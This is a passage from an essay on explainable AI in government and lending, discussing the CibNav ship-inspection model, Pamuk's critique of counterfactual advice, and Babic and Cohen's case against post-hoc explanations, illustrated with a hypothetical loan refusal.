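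The third case, CibNav, uses machine learning to estimate which commercial ships are likely to have accidents, so that inspectors can visit those first. The inspectors often asked causal questions, such as how a ship's score would change if the ship were shorter. The developers had started with a decision tree, a type of model usually considered easy to explain, but it grew to 49 levels and even they could no longer follow it. A more complex model made the effect of each factor easier to show. The developers also wrote a list of rules that approximated the model, but hardly anyone read the list.

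Knowing the causes let the inspectors correct the model. They thought it gave too much weight to ship length, because captains of small ships report fewer of their accidents. The data used reported accidents as a proxy for all accidents, and the developer could not have discovered the difference from the data alone. The inspectors also suggested adding staff turnover, a sign of bad conditions on board.

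Pégny presents these as preliminary cases, and they are weak evidence about the public. The workshop participants were Etalab colleagues and people who help others use digital services, and nobody systematically tested what they had learned. In the transplant case, the question about kidneys was Pégny's own. The ship inspectors use the score, but the shipowners are the ones affected by its results. Still, the cases make it doubtful that one kind of explanation would be enough. The inspectors wanted to know which factors changed the score, while the workshops and the kidney measure raised the question of why a factor was or was not included.

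### Advice from the state

Writing about governments in *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that explanations that tell people what to change have another drawback. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual explanation gives someone the power to get a result they want, but says it also gives the state power over them, and that "empowering subjection is still subjection". The person sees only one or a few of the possible changes, does not learn why those would work, and can only follow the advice or ignore it. If the result matters enough, ignoring the advice is not a real option.

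Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child. It might tell them to clean the house, but also to start psychiatric treatment or to move. Parents would probably obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk also discusses a real case. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and within about six weeks there were reports of 1,400 revoked visas. If the department had told each student which post led to the revocation, the explanation might have been accurate, but it would also have taught other students what not to write.

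Pamuk argues that people who follow an algorithm's advice make it more accurate and therefore harder to reform. This would be true if following the advice changed the outcome the algorithm predicts, but it doesn't seem true in general. If people put off moving only to qualify for a loan, their scores rise without their becoming more likely to repay, so the address field becomes a worse predictor.

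Pamuk does not think publishing a model's details solves the problem either. Most citizens could not understand the details, so power would pass to experts, many from private companies, who are not accountable to anyone for how they interpret the system. Pamuk instead proposes a system-level justification. Officials would explain in ordinary language how a system distributes benefits and burdens, defend that distribution by politically settled standards, and say who is responsible.

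If the invented bank were a public lender, its justification might include a test on 1,000 old loans in which the deduction for moving would have turned away 42 people who repaid and 18 who did not. The lender would then have to defend that trade-off and name the minister who accepted it. Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes would use the same figures, but Pamuk also wants somebody to be accountable for the outcomes. This combines a functional explanation with a demand for justification, and it suits questions that no single applicant can settle, such as how many good borrowers a lender may refuse to avoid one bad one.

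### Justified but unexplained

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) reject the usual methods of explainable AI for a different reason. They call explanations from these methods "insincere-by-design", because a separate algorithm produces them after the decision and they may not identify what led to it. Several explanations may also fit the same decision, so people cannot rely on them when making plans. People also cannot rely on them to assign blame, which usually depends on someone's actual reasons. Babic and Cohen doubt that these methods could satisfy a Canadian bill that would have required organisations to disclose "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".

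Babic and Cohen instead propose using models simple enough to understand directly, like the loan formula, and admitting the drawbacks. Suppose a neural network would have approved as many of the 1,000 old loans as the formula did, but with six fewer defaults and six more loans repaid. The bank loses 5,000 on each default and earns 500 on each repaid loan, so keeping the formula would cost it 33,000. Babic and Cohen would rather have lenders and lawmakers face that choice openly than pretend that an added explanation removes it. In medicine, using a simple model might lead to a missed diagnosis, and they accept that such a model will not always be the right choice.

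However, a simple model does not remove all of their complaints. Even the loan formula, which is as easy to understand as a model can be, supports three different answers to why the bank refused, although its simplicity lets the applicant see all three.

One could also ask for a justification instead of an explanation. Philosophers distinguish the reasons that motivated a decision from the reasons that count in its favour, and a justification needs only the second kind. On the bank's figures, a loan is worth making if the chance of default is below 1 in 11. If good evidence showed that 20% of people with the applicant's record default, the refusal would make sense for the bank however its model had reached it. Asking only for justification avoids the problem of faithfulness and would allow hospitals and banks to use accurate models that nobody can explain.

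But a good reason for a decision can hide a bad one, as with the employee who disliked the applicant's accent. If a model penalised a postcode because of who lives there, the applicant and the regulator would want to know, even if the refusal could be defended on other grounds. The model will treat other people the same way, and some of them will be good risks.

### Somebody else's missed payment

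Suppose the missed payment in the file belongs to another person with the same name. The applicant needs to know that the bank used a missed payment and that without it the score would have been 1.1, enough for the loan. The applicant can then ask the credit bureau to correct the record and the bank to decide again. The bank's overall policy may be fair, with published figures and a minister or manager who takes responsibility for it, and the refusal looks justified because people with a missed payment and a recent move do default more often, but neither fact helps the applicant.

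This is the best reply to Pamuk and to anyone who would accept justification alone, because a person has to know the causes of a single decision to contest it. It also shows that Pamuk's worry about obeying advice does not apply to every counterfactual explanation, since the applicant here uses the information to prove the bank wrong without changing anything about their life.

An applicant who accepts that the record is accurate but objects to the policy also needs to know what the address field was meant to identify. The applicant then has to show that the bank would have approved the loan without the deduction for the move. Otherwise the bank can agree that the deduction was a mistake in this case, remove it, and refuse the loan again.
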